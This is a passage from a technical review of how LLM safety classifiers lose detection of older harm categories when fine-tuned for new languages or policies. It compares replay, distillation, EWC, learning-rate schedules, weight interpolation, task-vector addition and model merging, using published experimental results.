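| Llama 3.2, 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same test |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | Same test |
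| Qwen3, 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The same harmless content had very different effects depending on the model and the language. Training Gemma on Hindi more than doubled the share of harmful English requests it fulfilled. Llama trained on Hindi became less safe in English and safer in Hindi. The small Qwen model seems to have become safer in both languages, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it may simply have become less capable.

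Testing only on an English retention set would have missed some of the damage. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma generally fulfilled fewer harmful English requests after training in another language. But after training on Portuguese, it fulfilled four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before.

Scores on a short general-knowledge test were not a reliable warning sign either, because safety sometimes worsened as they rose and sometimes as they fell. How far the models' internal representations of harm moved was related to safety in four of the six models, but the relationship differed between them. In both Llama models, the smallest movements went with the largest increases in harmful answers, while in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models, small movements went with more refusals. The smaller Gemma and Qwen models showed no consistent pattern. English training moved the representations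 furthest in five of the six models, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original safety scores. The Llama pattern resembles the WildGuard result, where a relatively small movement accompanied a large fall in refusals.

LoRA did not prevent the damage, but the extent of the damage depended on LoRA's scaling factor, which controls how strongly the added matrices affect the model. The main experiments used a factor of 8. With a factor of 2, Gemma trained on Portuguese fulfilled 36.8% of the English requests instead of 72.0%, much closer to the original 30.2%. AdaptiveGuard's settings correspond to a factor of 1, which may partly explain why its scores on ordinary prompts barely moved. A team that relies on LoRA to protect old categories would therefore benefit from testing several scaling factors.

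These results apply only partly to guards. A chat model can recognize a request as harmful and answer it anyway, while a guard only has to label it. A guard's localization data also contain safety labels, which these training sets lacked by design. Most of the models were very small, though a limited test with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters also found effects that varied by model and language. In that test, Llama 3.1 became less safe in English after training on either English or Hindi, and the English training did more harm. Hawkins and colleagues pool their 44 topics into a single score, so even for chat models the results do not show which kinds of harm a model handles less safely after training on a new language.

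## Experiments that mix old and new training data

Replay mixes old training examples, or substitutes for them, with new ones. The old examples counteract updates that would raise the loss on them, and they keep the share of unsafe text closer to that in the classifier's original training data.

Joint training also combines data from many languages and harm categories, but it trains a general language model on all of it at once, so the model has no earlier skills as a guard to lose. Most published guard experiments with mixed data use joint training. They can show whether a model's limited capacity makes it worse at some languages when it is trained on many, but measuring forgetting requires updating an existing guard.

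### The combined loss

Senarath and Purohit (2025), in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, use a standard form of the replay loss:

L = (average loss on new examples) + λ × (average loss on replayed examples)

Because both terms are averages, λ sets the balance between old and new data regardless of the size of each set. With 500 new examples and 2,000 old ones, λ = 1 gives the two sets equal weight, so each new example counts four times as much as each old one. If the team joins the two files and shuffles them, every example counts equally, which corresponds to λ = 4.

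Fixing the ratio of old to new examples in each training batch has nearly the same effect. A batch with 8 new and 24 old examples corresponds to λ = 3. A low λ makes forgetting more likely, and a high λ slows learning on the local task. A team can try a few values and compare the results on its retention set and a local test.

### Temperature sampling across languages

When a mixture covers several languages, the largest can crowd out the rest. Temperature sampling is a common remedy. If language i has nᵢ examples, training draws from it with probability

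pᵢ = nᵢ^(1/T) / Σ nⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1, each language appears in proportion to its data, and a higher T moves the shares closer to equal. The table shows what temperature sampling would do to the data collected for DuoGuard, a small guard for four languages. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, collected about 2.06 million public safety examples for it, most of them in English, but did not use temperature sampling.

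| Language | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.4% | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| French | 8.9% | 18.2% | 23.1% |
| Spanish | 5.2% | 13.9% | 20.7% |
| German | 4.5% | 12.9% | 20.2% |

At T = 2, training draws each German example about four times as often as each English one. This repetition becomes a problem when the local set is tiny. If a team mixes 500 local messages with a million English ones at T = 5, each local message appears about 360 times in a million draws, and the guard would probably memorize the local messages.

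### Choosing old examples by category

As with the retention set, a random sample would contain too few examples of rare harms. Of 1,000 examples drawn at random from the first Llama Guard's training data, only about six would be self-harm prompts. Sampling equally from each harm category avoids this.

Senarath and Purohit divide their memory of stored examples equally between tasks, so if it holds M examples, each of t tasks gets M/t. With a memory of 1,000 examples, two tasks get 500 each but ten get only 100 each, so each new task leaves fewer examples to protect the earlier tasks. A team maintaining a safety classifier could instead divide the memory by harm category and reserve more of it for severe harms.

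Within a category, the team can choose old examples at random, or it can group similar texts and draw from every group, which captures more ways of expressing the same harm. The gradient experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest favoring old examples whose gradients most oppose those of the new data, because these are the most likely to be forgotten. Like the retention set, the replayed set needs harmless texts that resemble harmful ones, and the two sets must not overlap.

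### Replay without the original data

Developers often release a guard's weights but not its training data. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian as guards with proprietary data sets. A team that adapts one of these needs a substitute for the original training data.

Public data are the easiest option. NVIDIA released CultureGuard, a dataset of 386,661 labeled samples in nine languages, under a license that permits commercial use. But public labels follow somebody else's policy. The team can run the old classifier on the public examples and replay those where its output matches the label, but this selects easy cases. People should read a sample of the disagreements, which include both policy differences and harms that the old classifier misses.

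A language model can also write new examples from the policy text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard trained mainly on such examples, using a policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers created a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary. For instance, requests about committing arson have counterparts about how investigators detect fire accelerants. The developers also made the generator imitate the style of real prompts, because generated text tends to be too tidy and a guard may learn to detect that tidiness instead of the harm.

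#### Soft labels from the old model

The old classifier's scores can replace the missing labels. Before the update, the team runs the old classifier on a collection of texts and stores its score q for each one. The cross-entropy loss then uses q as a soft label in place of 0 or 1, so its gradient with respect to the logit is p − q, where p is the new classifier's score. The new classifier starts out identical to the old one, so the gradient is initially zero. If the score for a text then drifts from 0.95 to 0.60, the gradient becomes −0.35, and training pushes the score back up. A soft label pulls the score back toward its old value whether it rises or falls, while the hard label "unsafe" would keep pushing it toward 1.

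This method, a form of distillation, works on unlabeled text, but the choice of text matters. Soft labels on news articles would do little to protect the detection of self-harm in chat messages. Senarath and Purohit call distillation's vulnerability to shifts between domains a major limitation. Soft labels also preserve the old guard's errors. If the old guard gives a local euphemism for suicide a score of 0.10, the loss keeps the new guard's score near 0.10.

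### Repairing missing labels with the old guard

The old classifier can also help correct the new data. Suppose it flags seven of the ten mislabeled self-harm messages in the loan-scam file, along with 20 of the 440 harmless messages about borrowing money.

If the team accepts all 27 flags as new labels, it fixes seven errors and creates 20 new ones. The file then has 23 wrong labels instead of ten, and the guard learns to repeat its old false alarms. If people read the 27 flagged messages first, only three wrong labels remain. These belong to messages the old guard missed, perhaps because they use local slang, so relabeling is least effective on the messages that most require localization.

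With only 450 messages, the team should reread them all. For larger sets, it can read everything the old classifier flags and a random sample of the rest. If the team can't decide how to label a message, leaving it out of training is safer than labeling it safe.

Joshi and colleagues used an older guard in a similar way. They asked a language model to adapt English examples to other cultures, then had four models label the results, including NVIDIA's earlier English guard. They kept an adapted example only if the majority label matched the original label, so the older guard's blind spots could affect which examples were kept. This filter removes many mistakes, but it also removes examples that really do become harmful or harmless in another culture.

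### Evidence from jointly trained guards

Five multilingual guards provide most of the evidence on mixing languages. None was built by updating an existing guard, so their results are about how languages or kinds of data compete.

| Guard | Starting model | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | Llama 3.1, 8B | 9 |
| PolyGuard | Several general models, including a Qwen model | 17 |
| IndicGuard | Gemma 3, 4B | 11 |
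| DuoGuard | Qwen2.5, 0.5B, retrained from scratch in each round | 4 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | Qwen3.5, 0.8B and 4B | 46 |

#### English scores with eight added languages

CultureGuard offers a useful comparison because NVIDIA's earlier English-only guard uses the same base model. The table gives F1 for harmful text in English.

| English test | English-only guard | Nine-language guard |
|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard test, prompts | 86.3 | 86.5 |
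| CultureGuard test, responses | 87.3 | 86.4 |
| PolyGuard test, prompts | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| PolyGuard test, responses | 75.8 | 74.3 |
| RTP-LX, toxic prompts | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| XSafety, prompts | 75.0 | 75.9 |

English scores fell by at most 1.5 points on these tests after the eight other languages were added. The CultureGuard test has about 1,960 items per language, so a one-point difference on it could be chance. The average prompt score across all nine languages on that test rose from 63.9 to 85.2. An 8-billion-parameter model can evidently handle nine languages. However, the newer guard also trained on extra disguised attacks, so the languages were not the only change.

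The F1 scores don't show the change in how much the guard flags. On XSafety in English, recall rose from 70% to 81% while F1 rose by only one point, which implies that precision fell from about 81% to 72%. In other languages, the XSafety scores are exactly what a test without harmless prompts would produce, and a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on such a test.

Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of training languages and tested each version of the guard on 17 languages. Going from two training languages to four raised the average prompt score from 79.1 to 84.3, while going from four to 12 added only another point. They interpret this as transfer to unseen languages, but part of the gain comes from the added training languages, which are included in the average.

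PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, also appears to perform well in English. On the CultureGuard test, its Qwen version scored 86.3 on English prompts, the same as NVIDIA's English-only guard. Its lowest score among the test's nine languages was 82.1, in Hindi. Without an English-only version of PolyGuard for comparison, these scores can't show how much, if at all, the other 16 languages reduced its English performance.

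#### Cultural and jailbreak data in IndicGuard

*IndicGuard* compares three training mixtures. Its summary reports average F1 scores on user prompts of 0.867 with generic harms alone, 0.865 with cultural examples added, and 0.880 with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety rules) added as well. It concludes that the added data improved the guard without catastrophic forgetting.

However, these three figures appear to come from a single finished model tested on different subsets. That model scores 0.923 on jailbreaks, so including jailbreaks in the test raises the average even if training on them had no effect.

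The separate results for each trained version instead show scores mostly falling as the developers added cultural and then jailbreak data. F1 on English prompts fell from 0.880 to 0.873 and then 0.861. Scores also fell at both steps in eight of the ten other languages, though usually by about 0.01 or less per step. This might reflect competition between kinds of data, but the paper doesn't establish that all three versions were given the same test. For the generic version, the pooled accuracy of 81.9% is lower than the accuracy in every individual language, which is impossible if the pooled test contains the same items as the individual language tests.

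The experiments offer more support for mixing languages. With generic data, the version trained on all 11 languages scored up to 1.8 points higher on prompts than the single-language versions in ten of those languages. However, it was also trained on about 11 times as much data as each single-language version, and the same doubts about the test apply.

#### Changing language shares in DuoGuard

Deng and colleagues trained DuoGuard on English alone, on English and French, and on English, French, Spanish and German. On a translated version of OpenAI's moderation test, adding French data raised the French F1 from 51.3 to 65.2. It also raised the Spanish F1 by 7.4 points and the German F1 by 12.9, although the training set contained no safety data in either language. Adding Spanish and German data improved results in those two languages, but it reduced the shares of English and French in the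 training data and slightly lowered overall performance.

The researchers rebalanced the data by having a language model rewrite examples in the target languages and adding only the rewrites that the current classifier got wrong. English fell from 81% of the original data to 13% of the first synthetic round, while German rose from 4.5% to 35%. Scores in the three languages other than English rose substantially after that round. Each time, the researchers retrained the classifier from the general Qwen model on the original data plus the additions. This avoids building on a damaged model but requires keeping all the data.

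Selecting only the classifier's mistakes can also raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 rewrites lose their original meaning, so their labels no longer fit, and that the classifier judges 90% of all texts correctly. It will misjudge about 950 of the correctly labeled rewrites. It will also judge about 450 of the mislabeled rewrites correctly, but these will count as mistakes because they disagree with the labels. About a third of the selected examples would then have wrong labels. The researchers filter the generated data to limit such errors, but a team that copies the method should have people check a sample after selection.

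#### Held-out data and false alarms in HaloGuard

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports two failures from poorly balanced multilingual training data. In an early version, the developers translated only harmful prompts. The guard learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. In another version, translated harmless text grew to 65.6% of the data, and the guard caught fewer harmful prompts in English.

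The developers then translated harmful prompts together with their harmless counterparts and limited each non-English language to eight records per subcategory. They did not remove any English originals to make room for the translations. English records make up 37.3% of the final training mixture, and translated harmless records make up 44.7%.

They also hold out part of each language's data, from 10% for high-resource languages to 70% for those with the fewest resources. Of 1,000 translated records, 900 would therefore be used for training in a high-resource language, but only 300 in the lowest-resource ones. This leaves more data for testing how well the guard generalizes to languages it has barely seen, but it also withholds training examples where they are scarcest. The main results do not include separate scores for the held-out data.

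The false-alarm problem persists. The smaller model flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 68.5% in the "Indic" group and 62.7% in the "Southeast Asian" group. The reported averages exactly match the 17 languages of PolyGuard's test, which suggests that the "Indic" group contains only Hindi and the "Southeast Asian" group only Thai. The results include no African languages, although the training data include seven.

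The developers attribute the false alarms to a shortage of harmful training examples in the two groups, but their own figures make this doubtful. Harmful text makes up a larger share of the Indic data (28.7%) and the Southeast Asian data (30.1%) than of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data (25.4%), where the false-positive rate was 22.5%. Such a shortage would also be more likely to cause missed harms than false alarms. The larger held-out portions or poorer translations might explain the difference, but the experiments did not vary either separately.

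### Replay in classifiers updated in sequence

Senarath and Purohit's experiments on hate speech and other harmful online behavior come closer to a real update, because the same classifier continues training as new tasks arrive. One task might be detecting hate speech about age, and the next detecting hate speech about gender. After each task, the training procedure stores some of the examples and replays them during the next one.

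The researchers tried to get more use from the small memory by replacing words in the stored examples with related terms from Wiktionary. They chose Wiktionary because it includes slang, and they tried to pick replacements that fit each word's meaning in context. In a racist insult, "Oreo" might become "race traitor", while in a message about food it might become "cookie". On three data sets, replay with this kind of augmentation outperformed ordinary replay.

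This setup is stricter than most guard updates because it treats hate speech about age and about gender as separate classes. Confusing the two counts as an error, even though a guard would block both messages. Measuring forgetting this way can therefore overstate how many harmful messages get through.

In one speech recognition experiment, adding Ukrainian raised the model's word error rate in Spanish from 4.09% to 90.34%. When the training data also included 1,000 old samples per language, the Spanish error rate was 4.82%, so a modest amount of old data prevented nearly all of the increase. The size of the effect may differ for safety classifiers, because a speech recognizer has to produce every word correctly, whereas a classifier usually chooses between two labels.

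### When mixing data makes a guard worse

Old and public data can contradict the current policy. If a country has legalized cannabis, replaying old examples that label home growing as unsafe teaches the guard the repealed rule. Public data sets also differ on what a guard should catch. RTP-LX labels an insult as toxic whether or not the message asks the system to do anything, whereas HaloGuard gives an insult without a harmful request a score near zero. Training on labels from both would give the guard conflicting targets for the same messages.

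Labels in public data sets often conflict with a team's own policy. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with public English test sets, and concluded that the test set's label was wrong under their policy in 51.5% of them. One set, for example, labeled "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. The developers were judging their own product, so the figure may be too favorable to it. Even a consistently labeled data set can be wrong for a team with different rules, so the team should relabel a sample before adding the whole set.

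Adding a large amount of other data can also dilute scarce local data. If the loan-scam team adds 50,000 English examples to its 500 local messages, the local messages make up only about 1% of the training data. The guard may keep its English skills but learn little about local scams. The team can raise the local share by repeating the same messages, but beyond some point it needs more local examples.

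Machine translation can remove the harm from a text while leaving its label unchanged. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that language models tend to turn slang into polished, formal prose. They also refuse some requests to translate harmful text. One refusal, written in Swahili, got past an English filter and entered the data as a translation. Refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful records in each language.

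Automatic checks catch only some of these problems. Joshi and colleagues translate each example back into English and keep it if NVIDIA's earlier guard gives the original and the back-translation the same label. This tests whether the label changes, so a mistranslation passes if the guard mislabels both versions in the same way. HaloGuard's developers tried using a language model to check translations, and it rejected 29 of 30 harmful Amharic translations that further checks, including human review, found to be accurate. They then stopped using the model to check translations into Amharic and several other African languages.

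Translation can also carry one culture's references into data meant for another. *IndicGuard* took its cultural examples from CultureGuard's Hindi data and machine-translated them into nine other South Asian languages, so its Tamil and Urdu examples were originally adapted for Hindi speakers.

### An illustrative mixture for the loan-scam guard

The following mixture is an illustration, and no experiments support its numbers. The team first rereads its 500 loan messages and adds the ten missing self-harm labels, which brings the set to 60 unsafe messages and 440 safe ones. It then adds English examples from all ten harm categories and translated examples from the nine categories other than fraud. Native speakers check the translations and rewrite them where necessary.

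| Source | Unsafe | Safe | Share of each training batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected loan messages | 60 | 440 | 25% |
| English, 100 unsafe and 100 safe examples per category | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| New language, 30 unsafe and 30 safe examples per category | 270 | 270 | 25% |

On average, 4,000 training draws include each loan message twice, each English example once and each checked translation a little less than twice. The team takes the English examples from public data, relabels them under its current policy and removes any that also appear in the retention set.

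About 40% of the text in each batch is unsafe, compared with 10% in the original loan file. If the old guard was trained on equal amounts of safe and unsafe text, the 40% share would lower an ideal classifier's logits by about 0.38, instead of the 2.20 expected with a 10% share. An example of an old harm that scored 0.80 would then score 0.73 rather than 0.31, so the guard would still flag it at a threshold of 0.5.

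The team also trains a version on the corrected loan messages alone, using the same number of updates, and tests both versions on the retention set and a separate set of local messages. If the mixed version still catches the old categories but misses too many loan scams, the team can raise the loan share to 40% and train again. If it misses self-harm messages only in the new language, the 30 translated examples are probably too few or too unlike what people there write, and replaying more English examples is unlikely to help.

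## Experiments that constrain or merge model weights

A team that cannot get a guard's old training data can still limit what an update overwrites. It can restrain changes to the weights during training, mix the old and new weights afterwards, or store the changes in a separate adapter and leave the original weights unchanged. All of these methods require downloadable weights, so they don't work for guards available only as an online service. Most of the experiments used classifiers other than guards, and those that used guards mainly measured performance on the new task.

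### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the old task:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

The sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates the importance of weight i. The team computes it by running old examples through the old model and averaging the squared gradient for that weight. *EWGN* (2025) compares the penalty to springs that hold the weights near their old values, with stiffer springs on the more important ones. If λ is 1, moving a weight of importance 4 by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the loss, while the same change to a weight of importance 0.1 adds only 0.0125.

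EWC needs old examples only once, to compute the importances. As with replay, these examples should cover each harm category equally. Otherwise, weights used only to detect self-harm would get a low average importance. EWC also treats each weight separately, but the steep directions that Peng and colleagues linked to forgetting probably combine many weights.

Experimental results are mixed. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tested EWC on altered images of handwritten digits. It greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed learning of new tasks. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a language model learned news classification, sentiment analysis and information extraction in turn. Plain fine-tuning lowered news accuracy from 82.0% to 55.5% and sentiment accuracy from 95.3% to 78.1%. EWC on the LoRA adapter, with one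 fixed penalty strength, left average forgetting unchanged. Two constrained forms of LoRA improved backward transfer by 4 to 5 points, compared with 21 points for replay.

### Lower learning rates for each new language

A simpler way to protect old knowledge is to take smaller training steps. Winata, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Massively Multilingual Continual Learning*, proposed LR ADJUST, which lowers the learning rate each time a new language arrives:

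new rate = max(minimum rate, previous rate × γ), with γ below 1

If the rate is 0.00002 for the first language and γ is 0.5, the rate is 0.00001 for the second and 0.000005 for the third, and it keeps halving until it reaches the minimum. The method needs no old data or extra memory.

The researchers trained XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on up to 51 languages, one after another. The three tasks were finding names in text, classifying commands to a virtual assistant by intent, and picking out details such as dates from them. The table shows backward transfer, averaged over five runs with different language orders. Values closer to zero mean less forgetting.

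| Method | Names, 40 languages | Details, 51 languages | Intent, 51 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −16.90 | −7.92 | −3.15 |
| Plain fine-tuning with LR ADJUST | −4.19 | −5.20 | −1.56 |
| EWC | −16.83 | −5.36 | −2.99 |
| EWC with LR ADJUST | −4.50 | −3.36 | −1.53 |
| Replay | −10.75 | −6.04 | −3.18 |
| Replay with LR ADJUST | −3.79 | −3.26 | −1.65 |

LR ADJUST reduced forgetting in every combination, and it did better alone than replay did alone. EWC barely helped on named entity recognition. Intent classification, the task most like a safety classifier's, showed the least forgetting before any of these methods were applied.

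A low learning rate could also reduce forgetting because the model learns less of each new language. Backward transfer would not show this, because it is the difference between each language's final score and its score right after the model trained on it. But average scores over all the languages seen so far also stayed higher with LR ADJUST, and scores on languages the model had not yet seen rose from 67.8 to 77.0 on the names task.

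In another test, which resembles localizing a multilingual guard, Winata and colleagues first trained the model on 10 or 30 languages together and then added the others one at a time. The initial joint training improved the final average, but performance still dropped sharply after they added the first new language. Grouping related languages in the training order did not help.

For a single update, LR ADJUST means using a lower learning rate than in the original training. The loan-scam team could try two or three such rates.

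### Interpolating between old and new weights

After training, a team can move the updated model part of the way back toward the old one by averaging each pair of corresponding weights:

θ = α θ_old + (1 − α) θ_new

If a weight went from 0.40 to 0.60 during the update, α = 0.3 sets it to 0.54. The team can test several values of α without retraining, and the final model takes no more compute to run than the original.

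Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, tested this on English text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa. They added new examples of existing classes to three data sets: commands to a virtual assistant, questions to a bank and news articles. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, then the negative flip rate against the old classifier, averaged over ten runs.

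| Update method | Assistant | Banking | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the general model | 83.4%, 3.3% | 86.2%, 3.0% | 88.0%, 3.4% |
| Continue from the old classifier | 83.2%, 2.8% | 86.3%, 1.6% | 88.3%, 2.4% |
| Continue with EWC | 83.3%, 1.6% | 86.1%, 1.2% | 87.9%, 1.6% |
| Continue, then interpolate | 83.4%, 1.4% | 85.5%, 0.8% | 88.0%, 1.5% |

Schumann and colleagues report up to three times fewer negative flips than retraining from the general model. On the banking data, more than half of the reduction came just from continuing to train the old classifier. EWC performed almost as well as interpolation, but it made training take up to 1.9 times as long and required a new training run for each penalty strength.

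Interpolation works only if the models between the two endpoints also perform well. The classifier trained further from the old one's weights stayed in the same low-loss region as the old one. The classifier retrained from the general model ended up about three times as far from the old one, and averaging its weights with the old ones produced models with low accuracy. A team that wants to interpolate therefore has to start its update from the old classifier.

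New classes are harder to combine with old weights. In a second experiment, accuracy on newly added classes fell rapidly to zero once the old weights dominated the average. On the news data, interpolation did not reduce negative flips compared with retraining. A guard might similarly lose a harm category it has just learned, or return to a repealed rule after learning the revised one. The team should therefore test the intended changes as well as the retention set at each α, and confirm the chosen version on fresh items.

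Averaging several updated models before interpolating reduced flips further. With four copies trained from different seeds, the flip rate on the assistant data fell from 1.4% to 0.9%, but training took four times as much compute.

These experiments trained models on the old and new data together, so they show that interpolation reduces the flips that remain after joint training. They did not test whether it can recover what a classifier loses when trained on new data alone. No one appears to have published a test of interpolating between two versions of a guard model.

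### Guard Vector

A guard developer fine-tunes a general language model to recognize harm. Meanwhile, another developer may train the same general model further on text in another language. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guard Vector*, combined two such models without any training. They work at KT, a South Korean telecommunications company, and built a Korean guard in three steps:

1. They subtracted the weights of Llama 3.1, the general model, from those of Llama Guard 3. The difference is a task vector, which they call the Guard Vector.
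2. They took a Korean version of Llama 3.1 from the company NCSoft, with the same architecture.
3. They added the Guard Vector to the Korean model's weights at full strength.

If a weight is 0.50 in Llama 3.1, 0.58 in Llama Guard 3 and 0.47 in the Korean model, the new guard gets 0.47 + 0.08 = 0.55. The researchers left the Korean model's embeddings (which turn words into numbers), output head (which turns numbers back into words) and normalization layers (which earlier research had found to be sensitive) unchanged. They also skipped any weights whose dimensions did not match.

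#### Results in three languages

The researchers tested how well the guards labeled an AI system's responses. They repeated the method with a second Korean model, Chinese and Japanese models, and Google's guard ShieldGemma, which is based on Gemma 2. The table gives F1 for the original guard and the version with the added vector.

| Guard and test | Original guard | With the added vector |
|---|---|---|
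| Llama Guard 3, KT's own Korean test | 82.05 | 91.62 |
| Llama Guard 3, Kor Ethical QA | 83.29 | 94.80 |
| Llama Guard 3, Kor Ethical QA, second Korean model | 83.29 | 87.38 |
| Llama Guard 3, ChineseSafe | 43.52 | 48.14 |
| Llama Guard 3, LLM-jp Toxicity (Japanese) | 73.40 | 80.66 |
| ShieldGemma, KT's own Korean test | 63.79 | 74.39 |
| ShieldGemma, machine-translated Korean test | 35.07 | 45.36 |

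F1 rose in every case, but the gain depended heavily on the local model. With the second Korean model, the gain on Kor Ethical QA was 4.1 points instead of 11.5. The Chinese result is still poor. Half of the texts in that test are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would get an F1 of 66.7.

On KT's own test, recall rose from 69.6% to 84.9%, while the false-positive rate rose from 0.08% to 0.41%. Part of the improvement could come from flagging more text, but another KT experiment suggests that this is not the main reason. It simulated streaming, in which a guard checks a response as it grows and blocks it at the first unsafe verdict. Checking every 50 characters gave Llama Guard 3 many more chances to flag each response, and it caught 78.2% of unsafe responses while flagging 5.2% of safe ones. The Korean guard caught more unsafe responses with far fewer false alarms when it read each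 complete response once.

On 108 harmless Korean responses that contained alarming words, false alarms rose from one to five, lowering accuracy from 99.1% to 95.4%. The increase is too small to rule out chance.

#### English and individual harm categories

Lee and colleagues did not test the new guards in English, so their paper can't show whether adding the vector preserved English performance. They tested the guards only on responses, although Llama Guard 3 also screens users' prompts.

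Their results by harm category are also missing, although both main Korean tests have category labels. KT's test includes 349 unsafe texts about self-harm, enough to detect a large loss in that category that the overall gain might hide.

Other developers have retested a guard on its old tasks after an update. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard fine-tuned from the smallest Qwen3Guard to judge more complex inputs, such as records of an agent's actions. On eight standard tests of prompts and responses, F1 fell by an average of 0.35 points, and no score moved by more than about one point. These tests still combine the harm categories.

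Building a Korean guard this way leaves the original Llama Guard 3 unchanged, so an operator who can reliably separate Korean from English traffic could keep the original for English and use the new guard only for Korean.

#### Further training on Korean labels

The KT team then fine-tuned the Korean guard on its own labeled responses. This raised F1 on complete responses from 91.6 to 98.8, but made the guard much worse at classifying partial responses, which the new training data lacked. In streaming mode, with a check every 100 characters, the share of safe responses that it flagged rose from 2.6% to 39.0%, and on Kor Ethical QA the share rose from 4.7% to 79.5%.

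Training instead on partial responses fixed the problem. That version flagged 1.1% of safe responses in streaming mode on KT's test and scored an F1 of 98.4 on both complete and partial responses.

Llama Guard 3 also did well after the same training without the added vector, with an F1 of 96.3 on KT's test and 94.2 on Kor Ethical QA, compared with 98.4 and 97.8 with the vector. The vector is thus most useful to a team with no local labels, and its advantage shrinks once the team has about 10,000 labeled texts. The fine-tuned versions return only "safe" or "unsafe", so the operator can no longer see which harm category a response falls into.

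### Merging several guards

Other researchers have merged models that each learned a different safety task. Merging search looks for the best mixture by trial and error. O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, trained small classifiers for single policies and a multi-task guard on a million synthetic examples that covered about 251,000 policies. For each policy they wanted to enforce, they then ran the following search:

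1. Select up to six of the best classifiers for that policy.
2. Draw a weight for each classifier and decide which parts of the networks to combine, for example only the attention layers.
3. Merge the classifiers and measure F1 on a labeled validation set.
4. Make weights that scored well more likely in the next draw, and repeat up to 50 times.

The best mixture becomes the final guard, which is also named UniGuard but is unrelated to the 2026 model. The table gives F1 for versions trained on synthetic data.

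| Test | Single-policy guard | Multi-task guard | Merged guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSet (prompt injection) | 80.11 | 91.67 | 91.60 |
| SafeGuard (prompt injection) | 92.73 | 96.50 | 97.01 |
| ToxicChat | 81.39 | 97.24 | 97.35 |
| SetFit (toxicity) | 90.04 | 98.09 | 99.16 |
| NVIDIA's Aegis | 81.65 | 86.46 | 86.80 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.22 | 87.15 | 87.16 |
| BeaverTails | 77.78 | 76.23 | 76.24 |
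| Average | 81.99 | 90.48 | 90.76 |

Almost all the improvement came from the multi-task training, and merging added 0.28 points on average. On BeaverTails, a test of content safety, both broader guards scored about 1.5 points below the single-policy one. This loss did not appear when the researchers trained on real data.

The search optimizes each mixture for one policy, so the seven scores in the merged column can come from seven different models. They therefore do not show that one model kept its performance on all seven tasks. O'Neill and colleagues do not report, for example, how a mixture chosen for toxicity performs on prompt injection. Even the multi-task guard received some extra training for individual tasks.

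In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested whether a merged model keeps two skills. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the copies with equal weights, using four common methods. The original classifier rated 77.0% of prompts correctly, but the merged models rated at most 12.9% correctly. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, compared with 88.0% for the refusal model.

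The refusal task vector was four to five times as large as the classifier vector in each layer, and it dominated the merged weights. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, so the collapse did not come from changes in opposite directions. The researchers then cut the refusal data from about 262,000 examples to 9,000, the amount they had used for the classifier. Three of the merging methods still kept at most 10.5% accuracy. The fourth reached 20.0% but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks.

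These figures may exaggerate the loss of recognition. Random guessing among four levels would score about 25%, but the untrained Gemma model scored 0.3%, so the test evidently requires the right output format too. A merged model that refuses a harmful prompt instead of rating it fails the test even if it recognizes the harm. Equal weighting also halves the classifier's task vector, whereas Lee and colleagues added theirs in full. A team merging a guard with another model can compare the sizes of the two task vectors beforehand and try several weights, but it should also check that the merged model still returns valid labels.

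### Separate adapters for each language or policy

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, A and B, to a frozen weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + AB. Switching the adapter off restores exactly the old answers. An operator can therefore keep one guard in memory with several adapters and load the right one for each message. But in the AdaptiveGuard experiment and the multilingual tests on chat models, a single adapter was active for every message, so it could still change old answers.

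IBM offers LoRA adapters that developers can add to its Granite Guardian models for specific tasks. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system with one adapter for each of six types of harm, such as violence and social bias. These adapters rewrite harmful responses instead of labeling them. A seventh adapter, the router, selects one of the six based on the response. The adapters become active only after a trigger phrase, so they can reuse the main model's processing of the conversation so far and avoid much of the delay that ordinary LoRA adapters would add.

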